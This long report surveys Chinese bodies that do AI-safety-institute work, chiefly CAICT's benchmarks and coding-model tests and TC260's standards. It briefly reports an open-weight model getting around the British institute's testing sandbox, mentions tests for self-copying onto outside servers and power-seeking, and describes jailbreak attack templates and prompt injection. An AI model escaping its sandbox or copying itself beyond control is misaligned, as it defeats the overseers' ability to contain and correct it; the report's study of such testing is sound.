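# China's counterparts to AI safety institutes: CAICT, BAAI and the bodies around them

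## What AI safety institutes do, and which Chinese bodies do similar work

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and helps to write standards for them, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. China has no national agency of this kind, but several Chinese organisations do parts of the work: a research institute under the industry ministry, state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, a standards committee and, since February 2025, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AISIs.

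The British and American institutes are the natural basis for defining what an AI safety institute does, and so for judging how much of that work these Chinese organisations do between them.

### The British and American institutes

Both institutes concentrate on safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them. A typical evaluation tests whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorts the early institutes' work into three functions: technical research, which includes the evaluations; standard-setting; and cooperation, both at home and with other countries. It takes these functions from an earlier paper that Guest co-wrote.

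As of October 2024, the British AI safety institute was the only one Elmgren and Guest knew of that developed tests for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. These tests check, for example, whether a model could copy itself onto servers outside its developer's control.

This work requires access to the models, which companies give voluntarily. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI to research, test and evaluate new models before and after their release. No law requires such agreements. The Slovene newspaper Delo, in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence"), points out that no American federal law or regulation obliges AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.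 Institutes can test open-weight models without asking, because anyone can download their trained parameters. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which the British institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Delo gives the American body an even newer name, abbreviated CAISSI, that includes "superintelligence". That would fit the Trump administration's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but it is unclear whether the change is official. The American centre's budget is about $15 million a year and the British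 institute's is nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the year covered by Stanford's 2026 AI Index and British developers released one.

These features give a checklist for the Chinese bodies:

1. The state funds the body or runs it.
2. It has technical staff who can test an advanced model themselves.
3. It gets access to models, ideally before the public does.
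4. It researches severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, as well as everyday faults.
5. Its work feeds into standards.
6. It exchanges methods and results with foreign counterparts.
7. It has no power to regulate.

The last item describes the type and doesn't imply anything about quality. It matters here because China has a regulator that can keep a model off the market, and its remit is much wider than testing.

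### Who handles AI in the Chinese state

The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set the general direction. In October 2026 they issued guidelines with 19 measures, including systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The guidelines create no detailed regulatory system and leave standards and enforcement to government agencies, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. Four of those agencies matter most.

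The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main online censor and its main regulator of generative AI. Companies must pass a CAC review before offering a generative AI product to the public. Elmgren and Guest think the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and oversees industry, and has its own large research and testing institute. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner, and its interest in AI safety seems to be growing. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the NDRC said in early November 2026 it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

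The four overlap. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks more independently than a chatbot does. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The CAC and the NDRC have also sent representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce is also involved, through a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

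Organisations below the ministries do the technical work. There are several types, and an organisation's type is a good indication of whom it answers to.

| Kind of organisation | Main example | Tie to the state | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry institute | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Belongs to MIIT | Tests models, contributes to standards |
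| State-backed laboratory | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Money from the city of Beijing and the science ministry | Builds and tests models, brings experts together |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) | Government backing | Builds models and tests them, including for severe risks |
| Standards committee | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Part of the national standards body, under CAC guidance | Drafts most AI safety standards |
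| Industry alliance | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | MIIT guidance, with CAICT in a leading role | Gathers companies and universities |
| University institute | Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Leaders with good connections to policymakers | Policy research and international dialogue |
| City institute | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | City of Beijing | Research on severe risks and tests for them |

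Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the standards committee, TC260, as the channel the CAC uses to keep its influence over AI safety, through regular updates to a national framework of risks. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the committee announced a new working group dedicated to AI safety standards and began recruiting members.

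### The 2024 search for counterparts

The most systematic attempt to match these organisations to foreign institutes is the October 2024 IAPS survey by Elmgren and Guest, who wanted to tell foreign institutes who in China would be useful to talk to. They read a fixed set of English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including the reports of Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. They also searched in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese engine Sogou, using two possible translations of "AI safety institute" and combining the term for AI safety with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. Finally, they searched Chinese government websites for the same terms.

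Elmgren and Guest included an organisation only if it met two conditions. It had to perform at least one of the three functions, and if that was only a minor part of its activity, there had to be more than one sign of it, such as several publications. It also had to belong to the government or have close links to it, which ruled out most university and company research groups. They also left out bodies that only fund safety research, such as the National Natural Science Foundation.

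The survey identified five organisations as the most promising. CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab each performed all three functions, while TC260 qualified for standards and the Tsinghua institute for international cooperation. The survey suggested talking to CAICT only about evaluations, to BAAI only about international cooperation, and to Shanghai AI Lab about both technical work and cooperation.

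Several other bodies made the longer list with reservations. Peng Cheng Lab, a government-funded laboratory whose researchers have worked on AI safety, has close links to the Chinese military. Two further standards bodies had done little on advanced AI. The Chinese AI Safety Network, which the researcher Zeng Yi announced, had a website only in English, which is odd for a hub of Chinese activity. Elmgren and Guest considered the CAC an undesirable partner because of its role in censorship, despite its power in China. The ranking therefore reflects suitability for foreign contact, and a ranking by power over Chinese AI would probably start with the CAC.

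The method relies on open sources, so it finds organisations that publish and would pick up little of any testing that the security services or ministries do in secret. Elmgren and Guest could not obtain the drafts of two national standards on large models to which BAAI had contributed, so they could not tell whether the drafts dealt with safety. They also did not know whether Peng Cheng Lab had supplied computing power for any advanced model since 2021. The bar for inclusion was also fairly low. A very large organisation could qualify with a few papers, which show that somebody there works on safety but reveal little about how much the work matters within the organisation.

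### No national institute by that name

As of December 2026, no national state agency in China is called an "AI safety institute". There were rumours of one in 2024, and in July of that year the Communist Party resolved at a major meeting to establish a system for supervising AI safety. CnAISDA, a coalition of existing organisations, appeared in February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris. Foreign institutes had by then formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as a bid for inclusion. A note later added to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the short version of its survey, calls CnAISDA China's "official AISI counterpart" and says that most of its members already appear in the survey. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer,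 Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also calls it an institute, but according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no staff or budget of its own in its early days.

Beijing-AISI is named like an AI safety institute, but the name easily misleads because journalists often use "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government. In this case it refers to the city, and Shanghai has also set up a municipal body with "AI safety" in its name.

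In autumn 2026, Delo reported that China still had no specialised central body for AI safety and that oversight remained divided among the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, the science ministry and others. The measures Beijing announced in October and November concerned monitoring, standards and export limits. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays on that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes this division of responsibility as deliberate. In it, Triolo, a technology analyst, argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was had been asking the wrong question, because Beijing was building a network of specialised organisations.

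He may well be right about the intention, but the network still falls short on the third item of the checklist. Triolo himself finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, in his view perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country, has legal authority to demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Delo writes that some government agencies lack the technical capacity to judge the most advanced models, while many of the best experts work in institutes that cannot compel a company to open its systems. Evaluators in Britain and America also depend on companies' consent, but China, unlike them, already has a regulator with a compulsory review before launch. As far as outsiders can see, that review has no firm link to the people who know how to test for severe risks.

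### What "safety" covers in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese translation of the British institute's name could therefore stay the same when the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security", a change of emphasis visible to English readers. Official usage is wider still. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy whom Elmgren and Guest cite, writes that the Party's demand for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI has historically been mostly about national security and the state's control over the technology. The guidelines of October 2026 repeat the formula. VOA notes that they use "safety" to cover cyberattacks, systems that escape human control and politically sensitive content.

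The word "safety" can cover very different things in Chinese AI tests. BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, has a "Safety and values" category, and one item in it checks whether a model produces text that "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. No British or American institute would count that as a safety test. Shanghai AI Lab has published SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that checks, among other things, whether a model will help a user with biological or chemical weapons, which is close to the core of what the foreign institutes do. FlagEval's category also covers help with cyberattacks and leaks of private information, so a model can do well in it both by refusing to help a hacker and by not slandering the Party.

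Observers disagree about whether the balance is shifting. Graylin and Triolo both attended the Shanghai conference. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and that misuse for weapons got comparatively little attention. Triolo left with the impression that severe risks were getting more attention, and official documents give him some support. A safety framework published under CAC guidance in September 2024 already raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and The Straits Times reports that the 2025 edition sharpened the scenario. But Graylin was describing what regulators spend their time on, not the concerns listed in official documents, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

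In July 2026 the Chinese authorities began work on a new safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, as the first concerns. Neither involves censorship or weapons, so it makes sense to check the individual test items before comparing a Chinese "safety" score with a foreign one.

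## How CAICT tests AI models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, tests AI models for safety several times a year and publishes at least some of the results. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes CAICT as a key think tank with a central role in AI standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments.

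CAICT measures more than safety. Its *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), a report on the AI industry in 2025, also covers the quality of training data at large state-owned companies, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model on Chinese chips and the reliability of the 11 platforms that offer R1 as a service. On those platforms, the average share of successful requests rose from 87% in February 2025 to over 99% in September. CAICT also estimates the size of China's AI industry, which it expected to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Most of this work helps companies build, sell or choose AI products.

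It is unclear how many of CAICT's staff work on safety tests, how much of the cost the state covers and whether companies pay to take part. If CAICT depends on fees from the companies it tests, it would have a reason to please them, which could weaken its independence.

### From registration to results

By mid-March 2026 CAICT had invited Chinese companies to register for its first round of safety evaluations of the year. It scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI.

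The round had five categories, and many of the tests looked at products built around a model:

- The internal safety of AI, which included the safety of models that write code.
- AI platforms, including the trustworthiness of the platforms on which companies develop large models.
- AI applications, such as smartphones with AI functions.
- The use of AI to improve security, including automated safety tests that rely on AI agents.
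- AI infrastructure, which included an "AI coding autonomy rate". Judging by the name, this measures how much programming a system does without human help.

CAICT works with the AIIA, an industry alliance it helps lead. Ding thinks CAICT's tests have kept going partly because the alliance brings in companies. Certificates presumably help too, because companies can show them to customers.

The published results usually show how a group of models did without tying scores to companies. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The tests included attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's own. One of the multimodal models was DeepSeek-VL-Chat, but the published scores don't show how it did.

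CAICT can test open-weight models without the developer's help, so some of its tests don't depend on registration. Its best-known safety results are for these models.

By December 2026, results from the June and July tests did not seem to be public, although the companies may have received their own.

### Fangsheng and the AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has two main sets of tests for AI models. Fangsheng (方升, or FactTesting in English) measures what models can do, and the AI Safety Benchmark measures whether they behave safely. CAICT's industry report presents them as separate frameworks, so a high Fangsheng score does not indicate whether a model is safe.

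Fangsheng, now at version 3.0, consists of indicators, test methods, datasets and software tools. It covers language models, multimodal models, agents and AI for robots. CAICT used it to compare leading Chinese and foreign models and estimated that the overall ability of the best language models rose by 30% in the year to December 2025. Chinese models matched foreign ones on basic abilities but were clearly behind on reasoning.

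The British and American institutes also measure capability, because a model's potential for harm depends partly on its skill at tasks like programming. But the abilities that CAICT's report lists for Fangsheng are ordinary commercial ones, such as in-depth research, following instructions and recognising scenes, and testing them does not directly measure dangerous capabilities. CAICT could treat a jump in Fangsheng's agent scores as a sign that a model needs closer examination, but the scores could not replace that examination.

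The AI Safety Benchmark comes closer to a safety institute's work. CAICT built it with more than 30 companies, research bodies and universities, and by January 2026 it had over a million test items. The items centre on social ethics, data security and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The benchmark also has more than 80 attack templates, which are ready-made ways of getting a model to ignore its rules. Testers can use them to check whether a model that refuses a plain request for something harmful still refuses when the request is disguised.

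### The benchmark since 2024

The first version, in April 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a mid-2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, notes that this version also had items labelled "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". These labels suggest an early interest in loss of control. How much the items could reveal depends on whether they question the model or test it as an agent, because what a model says about wanting power may not predict whether it will seek power.

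Of the three benchmarks in that review, only CAICT's had regular updates, with new results every quarter. Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had last updated their benchmark's page in December 2023, and the benchmarking group SuperCLUE had added no new models to its benchmark since January 2024. But the scope of CAICT's results seemed to be shrinking. Those for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucinations.

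Ding later corrected himself because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Even with these, the results published in 2025 covered much less ground than the 2024 framework, and they left out its power-seeking items. In a November 2025 report, CAICT treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term.

Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which kept the original areas and added three. A later issue of AI Safety in China calls it the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests so far.

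| New area in version 2.0 | What it covers | Published results found by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields | None |
| Scenario safety | Use in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport | None |
| Emerging applications | Agents and the platforms they run on | Agents on personal devices, first quarter of 2026 |

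The agent results show why the new areas were needed, since a test of the agents' text alone would have found little wrong. The agents CAICT tested, which run on the user's own device, seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse when told to carry out an unsafe or malicious task.

CAICT has also worked on agents outside the benchmark. When OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, spread rapidly through China in early 2026, CAICT researchers worked with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University to disclose one of its vulnerabilities and supply a patch. So at least some CAICT staff can find security flaws themselves, as well as run benchmark questions.

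There is much less evidence about CAICT's frontier safety testing. The test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of new risks and publish the results. The new framework shows that CAICT now thinks it should test for deception and loss of control. But CAICT hasn't published evidence that any model passed or failed such a test, whereas other Chinese laboratories have published their own frontier-risk results.

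### The July 2025 test of coding models

CAICT's most informative published test covers models that write code. CAICT worried that such models could make large, automated cyberattacks possible. It released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results in November.

The test covered 15 open-weight models from three Chinese companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from the GLM family of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT built its test set for coding models from fragments of code in real open-source projects. It generated risky samples from these fragments, then used attack methods to turn the samples into malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and covers 14 common programming functions and 13 attack methods.

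CAICT tested whether models malfunction, for instance by writing faulty code or inventing things that don't exist, and whether they help people who want to write malware. It looked for both problems in three types of task.

| Task | What the model does | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes code from a description in ordinary language | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
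| Code to code | Rewrites existing code | Models resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explains or describes code | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

The models did worst when the request came with an advanced prompt attack, refusing fewer than 40% of the time. A model that doesn't refuse may still write useless code.

CAICT then gave each model one of four risk grades, rating one "controllable", three "low", nine "medium" and two "high". "Controllable" appears to be the best grade, since it is listed before "low". Neither ChinAI's nor AI Safety in China's account of the test gives the thresholds between grades or the weight of each kind of task, so the grades are hard to interpret. Two models could both be rated "medium", one because it often writes faulty code and the other because it readily writes malware, and a safety institute would worry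 much more about the second.

These summaries also don't give each model's grade, but the totals show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high risk, the two worst grades. Eleven of the 15 models tested got those grades, and Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models in the test between them. Zhipu's four models could all have been among the four with better grades.

The 32.7% figure is alarming, and it concerns something that British and American institutes also test for. But the published summaries don't include a comparison with non-experts who had only a search engine, which is needed to judge how much the models add to the danger. CAICT also tested models that anyone could already download, so its findings came too late to influence whether the companies released them. The findings could still help businesses choose a model and developers improve the next one.

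### Hallucinations and DeepSeek R1's reasoning

Most of CAICT's other published results concern mistakes and forbidden content. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance, puts the hallucination rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which translates a slide version of the report, adds that all 15 models in the hallucination test exceeded 10% and that there were large differences between them. (It is a coincidence that the coding test also had 15 models.)

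CAICT distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in its governance report. A factual hallucination contradicts what is known about the world, and a tester can catch it by comparing the answer with a reliable source. The other kind contradicts the user's input or an earlier part of the conversation. For example, a model makes this error if it gets the date wrong when summarising a contract, even if no other source could prove the mistake.

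A hallucination rate of 10% is hard to compare with other rates because it depends so much on the questions, and obscure questions produce more hallucinations than easy ones. The results are still useful to a hospital or bank that wants to buy a model, but they provide very little information about severe risks.

The finding on DeepSeek R1 is unusual because CAICT named the model. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group tested the full 671-billion-parameter version and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk.

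If a company filters only a model's final answers, the reasoning can still contain material that the filter would have blocked, and many chatbots show their reasoning to the user. That material could be politically forbidden content or instructions for a weapon. ChinAI's account of the finding doesn't list the sensitive categories, so it is unclear whether the 6% was mainly dangerous information, politically forbidden content or something else. Because the Chinese notion of safety is so broad, the figure isn't a reliable measure of dangerous knowledge.

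CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often (a 200% increase) when a tester tried to lure it into doing so. Without the starting rate, it is unclear whether this was a rise from 1% to 3%, for example, or from 20% to 60%.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

On 13 July 2026, another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced a new safety benchmark and invited companies and experts to help with it. Chen reported that it will cover 31 specific risks in five categories. It will assess generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools will stress-test models and feed them large numbers of unusual inputs, under human oversight.

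The centre's project is separate from CAICT's benchmark, though much of the content looks similar. Both deal with harmful content, data protection, hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The clearest difference is that CAICT's version 2.0 explicitly includes the severe risks of deception and loss of control, while none of the centre's six headings does. Some of the 31 risks could still touch on them, for example under value alignment.

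The centre's case for a second benchmark under the same ministry was that current frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised platform to help with compliance. In Chen's account of the notice, the centre did not single out CAICT's benchmark, but the criticism seems to apply to it. CAICT itself had written in January that China's AI industry had no agreed system of safety tests, and that different organisations' results were hard to compare because they used different methods, datasets and measures. It also complained that there was no shared platform on which large and small companies could build tests together.

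The new project could fill that gap, or it could make the problem worse if companies end up with two sets of scores from two institutes under the same ministry and no way to convert one into the other. It isn't yet clear whether MIIT intends to merge the benchmarks or use them for different purposes.

### Can outsiders trust the results?

The most serious weakness of CAICT's tests is that the published results don't name the models. A business or foreign institute that reads that two of 15 coding models are a high risk will want to know which two. When CAISI, the American institute, assessed GLM-5.2, a newer model from Z.ai, it named the model, explained its methods in appendices and gave margins of error. It found that GLM-5.2 was well behind the American model Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test, and anyone who disagrees can dispute specific methods and figures.

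Anonymous results are easier to justify for closed models, which CAICT cannot test properly without the developer's cooperation. The argument is that companies would not register if a bad result could embarrass them, and that anonymous results are better than none. This argument is much weaker for open-weight models. CAICT could have published a named grade for each of the 15 coding models without anyone's permission. But an American agency can embarrass a foreign competitor, such as the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, more easily than an American company. American testing isn't wholly open either. The South China Morning Post reports that a White House order of June 2026 called for a classified process to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models.

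CAICT can more easily justify keeping its test questions secret than its grading criteria. Developers can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and its score then means little. CAICT's industry report lists cheating on leaderboards among the main problems of AI testing and describes the methods for detecting it as immature. CAICT could still explain what separates a medium risk from a high one, and how it weighs faulty code against malware, without revealing any questions. A planned industry standard on methods for testing the safety of large models might force it to be clearer, but as of January 2026 the standard had not yet become a formal project.

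CAICT answers to MIIT, which wants the Chinese AI industry to grow, and a string of damning safety reports from CAICT would not help. There is also little separation between CAICT and the government: four people from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote its governance report. But the American institute's parent, the Department of Commerce, also has an interest in the success of its country's companies, so if a link to a ministry that promotes business disqualified CAICT, it would disqualify the American institute too. The CAC, not MIIT, runs the compulsory review before launch, so CAICT has no direct role in deciding which products reach the market.

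CAICT's closeness to AI companies may be a bigger problem than its link to its ministry. It builds its benchmark with companies and runs it with an industry alliance. In its governance report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance and support. Researchers from Alibaba and CAICT together wrote *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark presented at a leading conference on language technology. Alibaba also made nine of the 15 models in CAICT's coding test. Ant Group, CAICT's partner in the test of DeepSeek R1, develops large models too, so it had a commercial interest in a rival's results.

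None of this proves that CAICT skewed a result. Testers need people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the companies. CAICT also published unflattering figures, including the 11 coding models with a medium or high risk. This is some evidence against bias, but it would be stronger if CAICT had named the models, because companies don't lose customers over bad results that don't identify them.

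Because entry is voluntary, companies can enter the products they are confident about and leave out the rest, so the results of a registered round may make the industry look safer than it is. In August 2026 the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reported that the US government had completed its own framework for evaluating advanced models, which was also voluntary. According to the digest, the White House also said that Chinese open-weight models did not have to undergo American safety tests.

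China's compulsory review doesn't seem to make up for this, because it doesn't seem to require the kind of testing that would reveal severe risks. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and to report problems to the government promptly. If she is right, a company with a powerful closed model could pass the CAC's review, stay out of CAICT's tests and never have an outsider check whether the model can deceive its users or help with a cyberattack.

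## How CAICT and TC260 shape standards and company commitments

China has no general AI law, and its 2025 legislative plans suggested no rush to pass one, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted. Lawmakers added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law later that year, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* it created no new legal requirements. CAC regulations bind AI companies, but in fairly general terms. Technical standards contain the details, such as how many questions a company must put to its chatbot and how many bad answers the chatbot may give.

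TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafts most of the standards on AI safety. CAICT takes part in that work, but it has more control over the industry standards that MIIT issues and the commitments companies make through the AIIA.

### From framework to mandatory standard

In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng describes Chinese policy as a series of layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. TC260 alone works on four kinds of document, which differ greatly in legal force.

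| Kind of document | Example | What binds a company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025 and 2026 editions) | Nothing directly, but regulators can judge a company by it |
| Technical document | TC260-003, safety requirements for generative AI services (2024) | Nothing by itself, but a regulator can demand compliance before an approval |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, the successor to TC260-003 | The same, and regulations or contracts can also refer to it |
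| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, labels for AI-generated content | The law: a company may not offer a product or service that fails the standard |

"GB" stands for *guobiao*, or national standard, and "GB/T" marks a recommended one. The Standardisation Law allows mandatory standards, the strongest kind, only for purposes such as protecting health, property and national security. The state has already used a mandatory standard for AI labelling, which took effect in September 2025, but not for severe AI risks.

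Even the framework has some influence on companies. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that the 2026 edition was not mandatory, but compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He also argued that companies that follow it will earn their customers' trust. His first reason is more convincing, because a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to study the framework, while few chatbot users will ever read a 48-page document.

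The order in which frameworks, standards and company practices emerge varies. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, describes a sequence from framework to national standard, then to sector rules and finally to each company's own practice. But TC260 published its safety requirements for generative AI about six months before the first framework, because the CAC had a new regulation to enforce and needed a test to go with it.

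### The CAC's channel and MIIT's channel

TC260 belongs to China's national standards body, so its standards can apply to every industry. The CAC, the regulator that approves chatbots, also guides TC260's work on AI, so it has a strong influence on the tests chatbots have to pass.

MIIT issues its own industry standards, which are voluntary by law, and in December 2024 it set up a committee for AI standards with CAICT as its secretariat. Such a secretariat gathers proposals, organises the drafting and collects comments, which gives CAICT a lot of influence over the content of the standards. One industry standard now in preparation covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

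CAICT also fills in the details of MIIT's regulations. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, CAICT and another standards institute plan to write supporting standards on how to assess ethical risks, how committees should work and what skills reviewers need.

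The rules let institutions hand their reviews to outside service centres, and CAICT has said it will explore setting one up. It could then write the standards for such centres while running one itself. The rules' safeguard against conflicts of interest only stops a centre from doing both the first and the second review of the same project.

The two channels overlap on AI agents. MIIT's side is working on the connection protocol, while TC260 is preparing a national standard for agent security as a whole. A company that builds agents will probably have to follow both, and will care most about whichever one the CAC asks for.

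### The safety requirements for generative AI services

TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, is the best example of a voluntary document becoming close to compulsory. TC260 released it at the end of February 2024. It followed a regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. The Interim Measures require any company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost every chatbot open to the Chinese public. But the regulation did not specify how well a model had to do in the assessment.

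TC260-003 supplies the numbers. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial offences, such as violating intellectual property rights
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy
- two risks of inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

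The benchmark that another MIIT institute announced in July 2026 also covers 31 risks in five categories, so the institute may well have taken its list from here.

The company must then check both its training data and its model's answers.

| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A sample | No use of the source if over 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
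| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

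Each refusal test has 300 questions, and a model can wrongly answer up to 15 that it should have refused, and wrongly refuse up to 15 that it should have answered, and still pass. A company could easily pass the first test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics or history. The second test makes that approach harder, because its question bank must include acceptable questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and culture. The questions that a model should refuse only have to cover the first two groups of risks, socialist values and discrimination.

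The company writes the questions itself, so two companies that both report 95% may have used question banks of very different difficulty. This makes their scores useless for comparing models. The company can also do the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does its own, three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, have to sign the report.

The company includes the results in its filing as an assessment report, along with its question banks, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for the people who label training data. The local CAC office reviews the application first and then passes it to the national office. Officials also test the model with their own questions, through an account or interface that the company provides, so a company that made its own test too easy could still fail. No law makes TC260-003 itself binding, but a company that ignores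 it has no realistic way to complete the filing.

In April 2025 the state turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November and keeps the same basic design. The standard is still formally voluntary. The change made the requirements more permanent and official, but it probably made little practical difference for companies already filing with the CAC.

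In one general passage, TC260-003 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it set no question bank or pass rate for these severe risks, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without testing for any of them. Concordia AI found that China's first national standards on AI security, published in final form in 2025, also concentrated on current harms and left emerging frontier risks aside.

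### Loss of control in Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 has been much more willing to discuss severe risks in its frameworks than in its test requirements. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that version 2.0 was not binding but thought it could preview coming technical standards and possibly regulations.

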